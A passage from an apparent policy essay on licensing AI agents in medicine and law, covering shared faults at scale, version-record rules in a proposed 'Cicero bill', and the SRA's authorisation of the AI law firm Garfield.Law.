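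Scale is a harder problem because every copy of a model shares its faults. Supporters can reply that developers can also correct a fault in every copy at once, and that handling many cases reveals it sooner. Both points are true if someone is tracking the outcomes that would show the fault.

But scale also makes discipline harder to use. When a board suspends one doctor, patients can usually find another. In Bergman's example, the agent works in a clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. Suspending its licence could leave the whole area without care, along with the areas served by hundreds of similar clinics. A regulator would be reluctant to act, and the company would know it. The Cicero bill's plan for closures deals mainly with patients' records and the insurance of past claims, and does not require anyone to take over the patients' care.

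Agents also change in a way that doctors don't. Frequent tests or a certificate that lapses after each change would largely solve this, but only if the licence holder knows when the agent has changed. Many companies build their agents on another company's model, so they may not know. The Cicero bill requires licence holders to keep a record of each version for two years, but exempts components they cannot inspect. Its example is general-purpose language models, which do most of the agents' reasoning. Two years may also be too short, because the bill makes companies insure past work for a year longer than patients have to sue. In a state that allows patients more than two years, companies could delete the records before the insurance ends.

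### An AI law firm in England

England has avoided some of these difficulties by licensing the firm rather than the agent. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services through AI. Businesses use it to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It drafts letters and court documents and guides the client as far as the trial.

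Before authorising the firm, the SRA asked how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented content. The system cannot suggest case law, because language models tend to make up cases. It takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of law firms. Its co-founder Philip Young planned to check every output at first and only samples later, much as Doctronic's physicians are meant to do.

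This arrangement handles accountability better than most of the licensing proposals. If something goes wrong, the client knows whom to pursue, an insurer covers the firm, and the SRA can act against a solicitor who has a career to lose. Excluding case law from the system's scope was also a good decision, because it prevents a well-known kind of error without anyone having to measure how often it occurs.

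But the SRA based its decision on the firm's processes and published no error rate or required number of cases. The client's approval is weak protection against legal mistakes, because a builder chasing an unpaid invoice usually can't tell whether a claim form is correct. A mistake can also harm the person the client is suing, who did not choose to deal with an AI. These risks are tolerable for small debts, where a judge still decides any disputed claim. They would be harder to accept in immigration or family cases, where a missed deadline can do someone much more harm than losing £10,000. If the firm grows, its solicitors will be accountable for far more documents than they can read, so the samples they check will need the same scrutiny as a supervising physician's.
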